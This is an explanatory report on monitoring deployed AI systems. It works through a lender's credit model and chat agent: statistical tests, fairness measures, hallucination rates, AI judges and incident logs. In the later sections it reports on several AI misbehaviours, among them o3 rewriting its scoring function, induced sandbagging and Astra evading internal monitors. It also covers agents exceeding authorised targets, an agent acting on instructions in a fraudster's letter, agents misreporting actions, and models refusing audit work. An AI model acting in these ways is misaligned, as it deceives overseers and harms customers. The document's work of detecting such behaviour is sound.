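Defaults take a long time to appear, so the usual solution is to track a proxy, an earlier outcome that tends to go with the one that matters. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could track how well the model predicts survival to day five. The lender can use missed first payments in the same way. It should first check on old loans that borrowers who missed the first payment defaulted more often, then repeat the check periodically because the relationship can change. For example, if the lender introduces a payment holiday for the first month, missed first payments will disappear but defaults will continue.

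Sometimes the correct answer is available only if a person works it out, which is expensive. For example, the lender's model relies on software that reads income from payslips, and an employee can check those readings by hand. Checking every payslip would defeat the purpose of the software, so staff check 400 each month, chosen at random. The sample has to be random because if staff checked only the payslips that customers complain about, they would learn what kinds of errors occur but not how common they are.

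When a model is checked on a sample, a bad month may be due to chance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to settle this with formal tests instead of occasional manual checks. A formal test limits the rate of false alarms, and its users can calculate how likely it is to miss a real decline. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, have a plan for surveillance after release. That figure comes from a check of 692 devices for a prospective study after release, so hospitals or manufacturers may be monitoring some of the other 91% less formally.

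Dolin and colleagues propose that a hospital first test whether its recent data differ from its data from before the model's release. If they do, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, or below a fixed minimum. The tolerance is important because, with enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose the lender decides it can accept errors on up to 8% of payslips. If staff find 36 errors in the sample of 400, the observed rate is 9%, but a true rate of 8% would often produce at least that many. If they find 44, the lender has good evidence of a problem, because a true rate of 8% would produce at least that many only about one time in fifty.

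The performance test runs only if the earlier test finds a change. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that tests comparing many inputs at once need large samples and can miss real shifts, so the lender would be safer running the performance test on a fixed schedule, whether or not the earlier test finds a change.

Dolin and colleagues also consider letting a model update itself continually as new data arrive. They object that this needs a steady supply of correct answers, makes it hard to establish which version produced a decision, and can cause the model to fit random noise. Their own approach assumes that cases within each period are independent of one another, and it does not yet cover chatbots and other generative systems. It is also still a proposal, so it is not yet known how much sooner hospitals would catch failures by using it.

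### Tests that stay valid when repeated

Monitoring repeats the same test many times, which ordinary statistical tests are not designed for. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run on fresh data every month, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12). Running it daily on dozens of indicators makes false alarms almost certain. One remedy is to divide the 5% among the twelve tests, but this makes each test less sensitive and requires the lender to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

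Another remedy is a running score that anyone can check at any time. Suppose the lender expects no more than 4% of new borrowers to miss their first payment and wants to know if the rate has reached 6%. The score starts at 1. The lender multiplies it by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5, each time a borrower misses the payment, and by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.979, each time a borrower pays. If the true rate is 4%, these changes cancel out on average, and the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. If the true rate is 6%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 660 borrowers. The lender would have that many within a few days but would still have to wait for their first payments to fall due.

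For organisations that track many measures and groups at once, Dolin and colleagues point to related methods that limit the share of alarms that are false.

### When acting on a prediction hides the error

The lender can't learn by waiting whether refused applicants would have defaulted, because they have no loan to default on. If it accepts 5,500 applicants a month and refuses 4,500, it can check calibration among the 5,500, but it can't calculate the model's sensitivity or its precision, which is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. If the model began to refuse thousands of reliable people, the default rate among borrowers might not change, and the lender's reports would then show no problem.

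The most direct solution is to lend to a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would refuse. If the lender accepted 1% of them, it would make 45 such loans a month, or 540 a year. If 20% of these borrowers defaulted, the lender would know the true default rate for this group to within about 3.4 percentage points. About 108 borrowers would have been unable to repay, so the lender should keep the loans small and treat those borrowers leniently.

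In hospitals, treatment can prevent the outcome a model predicts, so the model appears less accurate as doctors prevent more cases. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody acted. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of those cases, only 10 flagged patients develop sepsis. The model's precision then appears to be 10%, when it is really 40%.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations where the model never got worse. When the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured precision about 65% below. A hospital that relied on those measurements might switch off a model that was saving lives.

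Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the measured precision by adding the number of cases that the model's alerts prevented, divided by the number of alerts. In the example, adding 30/100 to the measured 10% recovers the true 40%. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it depends on a good estimate of how many cases treatment prevents, and nobody can fully verify that estimate from ordinary records. The alternative is to withhold the model's output for some patients at random. This gives a cleaner answer, but it is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts, and much harder to justify than giving a few small loans.

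Acting on a prediction can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. In worse cases, the prediction causes the outcome. If doctors give less treatment to patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die and the model will appear accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and keep a good AUC. A fall in AUC after release may even be a good sign, if the cause is that doctors are helping the patients at highest risk. A lender that charges risky borrowers much higher interest could also make its own predictions come true,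 since the higher payments make default more likely.

### Comparing groups

Averages can hide a failure that affects few people. If a tenth of applicants belong to one group and the model's error rate for them doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. The lender therefore has to calculate its measures separately for each group it is concerned about. Wong and colleagues did this for the new Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but found no other major differences.

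The simplest comparison is the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose that in one month the lender approves 3,600 of 6,000 applicants aged 30 to 44, the group with the highest approval rate, and 540 of 1,200 applicants over 60. The rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for applicants over 60 is 0.75.

People often compare this number with 0.8, a threshold that comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies would generally treat a group's hiring rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The threshold was a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at more closely, and it concerned hiring, not lending. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools also uses impact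 ratios.

A ratio from a small sample can be almost meaningless. Suppose one branch approves 27 of 60 older applicants, which again gives a rate of 45% and a ratio of 0.75. With the comparison rate held at 60%, the 95% range for the branch's ratio is roughly 0.54 to 0.96, so the branch could be treating older applicants very badly or almost the same as everyone else. The same calculation for all 1,200 older applicants gives a range of about 0.70 to 0.80. A year of applications at the same rates would narrow the branch's range to about 0.69 to 0.81.

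Even a precise impact ratio doesn't show whether the refusals were correct, so the lender also has to compare error rates. The most relevant here is the false refusal rate, the share of people who would have repaid but whom the model refused. The lender can estimate it only with outcomes for people the model would refuse, which is another reason to make the small random loans.

Looking for groups nobody thought to check is harder. Dolin and colleagues suggest marking each prediction as right or wrong, then testing whether the errors have shifted towards particular kinds of people, even if the total number of errors hasn't changed. A search through hundreds of groups will probably find some with high error rates just by chance, so the lender should confirm any finding on new data before acting on it.

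### Why some fairness measures conflict

It would be convenient if a fair model passed every test of fairness, but when groups differ in how often they default, this is generally impossible. Suppose the lender knew what every applicant would do, and its model had the same precision and the same sensitivity for two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
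| Refused | 240 | 120 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 120 | 60 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| False refusal rate | 120 of 800 = 15% | 60 of 900 = 6.7% |

A refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model refuses the same share of future defaulters in each. The impact ratio is 0.76/0.88, or 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet a person who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused in group A as in the other group.

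If p is the share of a group that would default, the false refusal rate equals p/(1 − p) × sensitivity × (1 − precision)/precision. When sensitivity and precision are the same for both groups, the group with the larger p must have the higher false refusal rate, unless the model makes no false refusals at all. The lender could reduce the false refusal rate in group A by refusing fewer people there, but it would then catch fewer of that group's future defaulters. The dispute between ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS was largely about which side of this trade-off to accept.

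The harms that the lender wrote down earlier can help it make that choice, which statistics can't settle. One of those harms was that the model refuses older applicants who would have repaid. The false refusal rate measures this, so it should be the main indicator for that harm, with the impact ratio as an early warning while the outcomes are still unknown. The lender should record its choice before it sees the results, because otherwise it will be strongly tempted to pick whichever measure the model passes.

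### Working without demographic data

The lender knows its applicants' ages but probably not their race, because US rules generally prevent lenders from asking about it for loans other than mortgages. A lender in this position can invite applicants to answer a voluntary survey after the decision, and store the answers where the people making loan decisions can't see them. People who were refused may be less willing to reply, so the lender should compare the approval rate of those who answered with the rate for all applicants.

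The lender can also estimate race from surnames and addresses, as US regulators have done in lending cases. The estimates are wrong for many individuals, and the errors can hide a disparity. For example, suppose two groups have the same numbers as before, 6,000 people with a 60% approval rate and 1,200 with a 45% rate, and the method puts a random 10% of each group in the other. The smaller group then appears to have 1,680 members, 600 of whom belong to the larger group. Its approval rate appears to be 50%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, which would pass the four-fifths rule. Real errors can also exaggerate a gap, because surnames and addresses are related to income and so the errors are not random. The lender should test the method on people whose race it does know, such as mortgage customers, before trusting the result.

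Some checks need no personal data. The lender can use its model to score pairs of invented applications that differ in only one detail, such as the postcode, and compare the results. If moving an applicant from one district to another lowers the score, the lender should find out whether borrowers in that district default more often or whether the model is using the postcode as a stand-in for race. Both can be true, in which case the lender has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using the postcode.

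## Measuring what chatbots and agents say and do

The lender can eventually check a predicted default against what the borrower did, but most of what its chat assistant writes has no later outcome to check it against. A customer who asks how to lower her monthly payment could receive many different good answers, and a bad one could be false, incomplete, or correct only for a different customer. A person or a program therefore has to read the answer and grade it against written rules.

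Those rules have to be specific. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that regulators have defined fairness in numbers, as in the four-fifths rule, while much work on AI safety still relies on people to recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. Two employees relying on their own judgement will count different things. The lender might define an answer as unsafe if it reveals another customer's details or tells someone in arrears to stop paying.

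### Rates and their denominators

Some of these rates apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as changing a record or sending an email. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish.

| Rate | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Answers containing at least one false statement | Answers containing at least one statement that someone could check |
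| Unsafe answer | Answers that break the written safety rules | Requests that could lead to such an answer |
| Wrongful refusal | Legitimate requests that the assistant declines | All legitimate requests |
| Task failure | Tasks that the agent abandons or gets wrong | All tasks that the agent starts |
| Unauthorised action | Runs with at least one action that the agent had no permission to take | All runs |

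Suppose 20,000 of the lender's 200,000 monthly conversations include a payment date, and the assistant gets 400 of those dates wrong. The error rate is 2% of conversations with a date, but 0.2% of all conversations. If twice as many customers ask about dates next month and the total number of conversations stays the same, the 0.2% will double even though the assistant is no worse. The lender should track the error rate among conversations with a date to judge the assistant, and the number of errors to know how many customers might pay a late fee.

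The share of answers that contain an error also depends on their length. If each statement has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with 20 statements has about an 18% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.99^20). An assistant that starts writing longer answers will therefore have a higher error rate per answer, even if it is just as accurate per statement.

The unsafe-answer rate is useful only alongside the wrongful-refusal rate, because an assistant that refuses everything never gives an unsafe answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, therefore compares the two. It also warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around requests that its existing models handled badly. A lender that copied such a rate into its own risk assessment would probably overestimate the danger.

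The same document cautions against comparing its scores with those in earlier ones, since OpenAI's policies, test questions and grading methods change. The lender will have this problem whenever it changes its grading rules. It should keep a few hundred old conversations and regrade them under the new rules, to tell a change in the assistant from a change in the grading.

### One name for several hallucination rates

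A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly or declined to answer. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

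Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on this test in the fall of 2026, answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was about 57%, because that rate is wrong answers as a share of the 21% of questions it did not get right, not of all its answers.

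The definition can even reverse a ranking, as with these two invented models:

| Result on 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong | 60 | 100 |
| Declined | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 6% | 10% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 20% |

Model B is better at recognising what it doesn't know, but a customer who acts on the answers is safer with model A.

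Guessing is worth measuring because, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. Its net score subtracts wrong answers but does not penalise refusals. The questions are also hard, and when the firm launched the test, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer one correctly. The results don't predict how often an assistant with access to the account records will misstate a payment date.

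Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 4.2% and 12.2% for the same two models on an internal hallucination benchmark. That benchmark appears to count misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, which is a different failure from the one Artificial Analysis measured.

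Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that OpenAI changed the 4.2% to 2% on the day of the launch and had changed it back by the following evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and settings. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card barely describes the test and omits the number of questions, which affects how precise the rate is. A rate of 4.2% would have a 95% range of about 2.8% to 6.3% with 500 questions and about 3.7% to 4.8% with 5,000. The lender should record the definition, the denominator, the number of cases and the model version beside every rate it reports.

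### Where the evidence comes from

The lender can have employees read a random sample of conversations. This is the only source that gives an unbiased estimate on its own, provided the readers grade correctly. The readers need to see the account record beside the chat, or they will pass a fluent answer that gives the wrong date. Two people should independently grade some of the same conversations to show how often they disagree. The main weakness is that a sample small enough to read will contain few or no rare failures.

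Automatic filters apply fixed rules to every conversation. One filter could compare each date in a chat with the account record, and another could look for card numbers. Filters cost little to run and are consistent, but they find only what someone thought to specify. A filter that looks for "3 March" may miss "the first Tuesday of next month". Vadlamani and colleagues warn that using filters to choose which data an audit covers adds further errors. If the lender's filter for payment questions misses customers who write "when do you take my money", the resulting error rate will exclude those customers. Filters that block things can also interrupt legitimate work, as OpenAI acknowledges its automatic safety checks on Astra sometimes do. The lender should count such interruptions as wrongful refusals.

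An AI judge is a language model that grades or flags the outputs of another AI system. It can read every conversation and apply rules too loose for a filter, such as whether an answer would mislead someone in debt. But it makes mistakes, and nobody may act on its findings. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the judge that their company, Lumivate, had built into an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. People read computer-generated test conversations in full and compared their findings with the system's verdicts. In one batch they identified nine recurring problems, two of which the system had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, but the system had not marked any of the conversations as failed.

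Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. Whether a conversation passed or failed depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, not on the judge's scores.

The judge was also weak on faults that span several messages. In one case a customer ordered, mentioned a dairy allergy halfway through and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The order's safety depended on what was already in the cart, which the last reply didn't show. This was a company's small study of its own product, so the catch rate may not apply elsewhere. The lender can still apply the study's lesson about wiring by planting a serious error in a test conversation and checking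 whether the head of customer service hears about it.

Privacy-preserving summaries let analysts see what people use a system for without reading their conversations. The best-known example is Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations, because their descriptions could identify someone. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions.

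A tool like this could show the lender that thousands of customers ask its assistant about welfare benefits, a use that nobody had listed as a possible harm. It could not show whether the answers were right. Dropping small groups also removes rare harms, and a poor summary can put a conversation in the wrong group. OpenAI notes that outsiders generally cannot see real conversations, so the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the company that built it. OpenAI researchers have studied whether outside groups could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations, as a substitute.

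### Correcting an imperfect AI judge

Suppose an AI judge flags 4% of the lender's conversations. People have tested it and found that it catches 80% of bad conversations (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of good ones (its specificity). Its flags are a mixture of real problems and false alarms:

share flagged = true rate × 0.80 + (1 − true rate) × 0.02

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

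For 200,000 conversations, the rounded numbers are:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,100 | 3,900 | 8,000 |
| Cleared | 1,000 | 191,000 | 192,000 |
| Total | 5,100 | 194,900 | 200,000 |

The judge clears 98% of good conversations, but these are so much more common than bad ones that nearly half its flags are wrong. Trends in the flag rate need correcting too. If the share of conversations flagged rises by 25%, from 4% to 5%, the share that are actually bad rises by 50%, from 2.6% to 3.8%.

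Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the lender's judge, the crossover between the two is at about 9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. That judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its crossover is near 20%. The correction barely changed raw rates of around 20%, but it would cut a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

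The sensitivity and specificity are estimates, based on conversations that both people and the judge have graded. If the lender's figures came from 100 bad conversations and 500 good ones, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% range for the true rate of about 0.7% to 4.0%, or 1,400 to 8,000 bad conversations a month. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Grading 2,000 good conversations instead of 500 would narrow the range to about 1.7% to 3.4%, while grading more bad ones would barely narrow it. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, perhaps ten of each kind, to decide which kind to grade more of.

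Finding 100 bad conversations takes a lot of work when only one in forty is bad. Taking them only from those the judge flagged would make its sensitivity appear to be 100%, because the judge caught every one of them. The graders also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check whether recommended products existed in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict and that this drew people towards it.

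That study also includes a case where the correction failed. For a set of film recommendations, specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable with weak judges, whose sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, an increase of one percentage point in the share of items flagged would raise the estimate by ten points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the correction cannot recover the true rate if a judge flags nothing, as happened in the batch of 100 ordering conversations.

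The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates have stayed the same. It still works if bad conversations become more or less common, but it can fail if they start to look different. After the AI company updates the assistant, the assistant's mistakes may be more fluent and harder to catch, so the lender should have people grade a new set of conversations.

A judge's individual verdicts can be unreliable even when its overall rate has been corrected well. The judge in the catalogue study made 24 errors, 8 false alarms and 16 misses. These partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was off by only four percentage points. The lender could use such a judge to report a monthly rate, but a person should read the conversation before anyone contacts a customer or disciplines an employee over it.

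### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose employees read 1,000 random conversations and find none in which the assistant revealed another customer's details. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the same calculation as for the lender's 3,000 trial conversations. At 200,000 conversations a month, that would be 600 leaks a month.

This is the rule of three. When a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that leaks affect fewer than 20 conversations a month, or 0.01%, the lender would need 30,000 clean reviews. The limit also holds only if readers never miss a leak. If they catch only 80%, the limit after 1,000 clean reviews rises to 750 a month. Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to their ordering agent. Since the system caught none of 23 defects, its true catch rate for defects of that kind was probably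 below 3/23, or 13%.

Random reading is therefore a poor way to find rare failures. In the earlier example, 100 flagged conversations would contain about 51 bad ones, compared with two or three in a random 100. But employees who read only flagged conversations will never learn what the judge misses, so they should also read some that it cleared. About five in every 1,000 of those would be bad. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated monitoring and human checking as an open question, and the lender will have to set its own by tracking whether flagged or cleared conversations keep turning up problems it didn't expect. For a harm as serious as a leak, a filter that checks every account number in a reply against the customer's own is more useful than any sample.

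### What an agent's log should contain

Suppose the lender later lets the assistant change payment dates and send documents, which makes it an agent. A transcript of the chat is no longer enough, because the customer sees only what the agent reports about its actions. The lender needs a log of each run that contains:

- the customer's request, the model version and the standing instructions in force
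- what the agent had permission to do at the time
- every action in order, with its time, its exact inputs and the reply from the lender's systems
- attempts that failed or that the system blocked
- any approval, with the name of the person who gave it
- the affected records before and after the run

Logs should include the replies an agent receives from other systems. Without them, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent invented a balance or repeated a wrong one from the database. Logs should also include blocked attempts. If an agent tried three times to open a stranger's account, the lender would want to know, even though nothing changed. When one agent hands work to another, both logs need the same run number. Agents must not be able to edit the logs.

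Some suppliers also provide the model's written reasoning, which can explain an odd action, but the lender shouldn't rely on it. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

A reviewer has to judge the run as a whole. For example, a customer uploads a letter from a fraudster and asks the agent to deal with it. The agent opens her account, reads the letter, sends a year of statements to the "financial adviser" named in it, and tells her that the documents are on their way. A judge that graded each step separately could pass all of them, because she is entitled to her statements, the agent has permission to send documents, and its final message is polite and true. The fault is that the agent sent the statements because of what it read in the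 letter, so the reviewer has to consider those two steps together.

Conversely, an agent can report that it has moved a payment date when it hasn't. The lender can catch this by comparing the final record with the request. Some agent benchmarks check the final state of a database in this way. Zhang and colleagues note that this method avoids depending on an AI judge but does not show where a run went wrong.

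Small risks also add up over long runs. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being unauthorised, independently of the others, about 4% of 40-action runs will contain at least one unauthorised action. In practice, the chance depends heavily on the situation. After its models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gave agents difficult or impossible tasks. Without the usual safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company has since cautioned that seeing no failures in a test does not establish reliability in other settings.

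### How reliably AI reads agents' logs

Agents produce far more text than people can read, so organisations increasingly use AI to read it. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested AI auditors on agent logs that people had already labelled for misbehaviour, and found that the auditors were generally good at spotting it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests in October 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

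Researchers tested whether AI auditors could catch reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that scored its work so that it would always pass, and every auditor caught it. With the auditors set to flag 5% of innocent runs, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its reasoning. Models that sandbag without being told to may be easier or harder to catch.

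A 5% false alarm rate is high for everyday monitoring. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved sandbagging, an auditor with this accuracy would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, so 86% of its flags would be wrong. Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch more real cases produced more false alarms. They conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Two of the models they tried, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the work at all.

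Fixed rules can do part of the job. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first counts the violations that a program can prove, then has an AI judge review the remaining runs. If the program proved violations in 5% of runs and the judge flagged 10% of the rest, the total would be 5% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14.5%. ScopeBench's judge flags too many runs, so the study treats the proven share as a lower bound and reports a corrected total as an additional check. The lender could do the same, using a program that looks for any action not on the agent's list of permitted actions.

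AI does worse when it has to work out what happened than when it has to apply a label. *How good are slop vestigators* tested models as investigators of a swarm of agents, and the best identified up to 51% of the findings on the researchers' list. More capable models did better, and so did models given more time. METR relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, and warned that one of these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

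An AI auditor might also favour models from its own maker, but the evidence so far is thin and mixed. In the catalogue study, the judge's errors were almost the same for recommendations from its own maker's model as for the others. In the swarm study, OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. This was still true when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic, which suggests that bias towards OpenAI was not the whole explanation. The lender could give the same hundred logs to models from two companies and have a person read the ones on which the models disagree, though this would miss mistakes that both make.

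## Counting incidents, complaints and wider effects

The lender can grade conversations to learn how often its assistant gives a wrong payment date. It needs an incident log, which records every known harm and near miss, to learn how many customers then paid a late fee.

Staff should be able to add an entry on suspicion. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, works this way. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and explain that the database does not rule on every claim. If the lender's employees had to prove that the assistant caused a late fee before they logged it, many would log nothing. They can mark the entry as alleged, and an investigator can later confirm or reject it. Each entry should contain:

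- what happened, when, and who reported it
- the system and its version, and whether the AI or a person made the final decision
- the number of people affected, and what they lost or nearly lost
- a severity grade
- the cause, once someone has investigated
- an incident number that every later report of the same event repeats

If one faulty update gives 400 customers the wrong date, the lender should log one incident affecting 400 people. Recording both numbers keeps the error from looking trivial or like hundreds of separate faults.

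Leaving out these details creates a lot of work later. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied the crash reports that operators of self-driving cars must send to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 covered only 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates as new reports and two firms often reported the same crash. The researchers excluded 239 incidents because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or they did not consider the event a crash. They dropped two more that had no usable description, which left 736. No field recorded who was driving at the moment of impact, so the researchers had to read the descriptions, most of which the companies had partly blacked out.

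Severity grades need concrete definitions. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two expert reviewers separately graded the same ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They worked from incomplete public reports, so the lender's staff should agree more closely, particularly if grade 2 is defined as "a loss under $100 that we have refunded" instead of "minor". A near miss needs a second grade for what could have happened. For example, if an employee stops the assistant from sending a customer's bank statements to a stranger, the actual harm is negligible but the potential harm is serious.

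The cause field in an incident report should stay blank until someone has examined the system's records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AI Incident Database attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", based on public information. That label may help researchers group incidents, but an engineer could not tell from it what to fix.

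### Turning a count into a rate

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes together how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how much of that harm anyone reports. The lender's log could double for any of these reasons:

| | Conversations with a payment date | Late fees caused per 1,000 | Share reported | Incidents logged |
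|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 20,000 | 5 | 20% | 20 |
| More customers ask | 40,000 | 5 | 20% | 40 |
| The assistant gets worse | 20,000 | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| Customers report more | 20,000 | 5 | 40% | 40 |

The lender can identify the second row by dividing the count by the number of conversations (the exposure). To tell the last two apart, it needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as its daily comparison of the dates in chat logs with the account records. If the share of wrong dates hasn't changed, customers are probably reporting more. A lender that adds a "report a problem" button should expect its count to rise, and should not punish the manager who added it.

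Real counts also change when reporting rules or detection efforts change. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold for self-driving cars in June 2025. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the earlier crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, so the number of reports could fall sharply even if the driving does not improve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the number of accounts Anthropic bans partly reflects how much it invests in detection.

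Mengesha and colleagues suggest fixing the denominator in advance by writing a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The lender's question might be "Among customers with a payment due who ask the assistant for the date, how many each month pay a late fee because of its answer?" The researchers recommend giving no estimate if the plausible answers differ by more than a factor of 100.

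Mengesha and colleagues then compare the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per use. Suppose monthly conversations double to 40,000 and wrongful late fees rise from 100 to 150. The rate falls from 5 to 3.75 per 1,000 conversations, so they would call the situation "mitigating", even though 50 more customers a month are paying fees they don't owe.

### Complaints, appeals and overrides

Complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. They come only from people who noticed the problem, knew where to complain and had the time, so a group that complains little may still be badly served. A lender, for example, can check for this by comparing each group's complaint rate with its error rate in a random sample.

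Appeals are similarly selective. Suppose the lender refuses 4,500 applicants a month, 90 of them appeal, and loan officers reverse 30 refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the one-third reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals. If the reversals were right, at least 30 of the 4,500 refusals (0.7%) were wrong, and the true number could be much higher. The reasons for the reversals are often more useful than the rate. If 20 of the 30 applicants lived on pensions, the model is probably misreading pension income.

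Suppose loan officers overrule 200 of the scoring model's 10,000 recommendations a month. Planted test cases can show whether this low rate reflects a good model or officers who no longer check its recommendations. The lender copies old applications, changes the personal details and attaches recommendations that are clearly wrong under its own rules. It mixes a few of these cases into each officer's normal work, and its software stops the resulting decisions from reaching a customer or a credit bureau. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags.

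If officers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the 200 overrides suggest that the model made about 222 wrong recommendations (200/0.9) and that about 22 got through. If they catch only 5, the same 200 overrides suggest about 2,000 wrong recommendations, of which about 1,800 got through. Both calculations assume that every override was correct and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. Managers should tell staff that some errors are planted. They should also check how often officers overrule good recommendations, because an officer who overruled everything would catch every planted error.

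### Estimating harm that nobody found

Comparing two incomplete searches can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose customers complain about 60 bad conversations in a month. Separately, employees review conversations flagged by an AI judge and confirm that 40 are bad, including 12 that customers also complained about.
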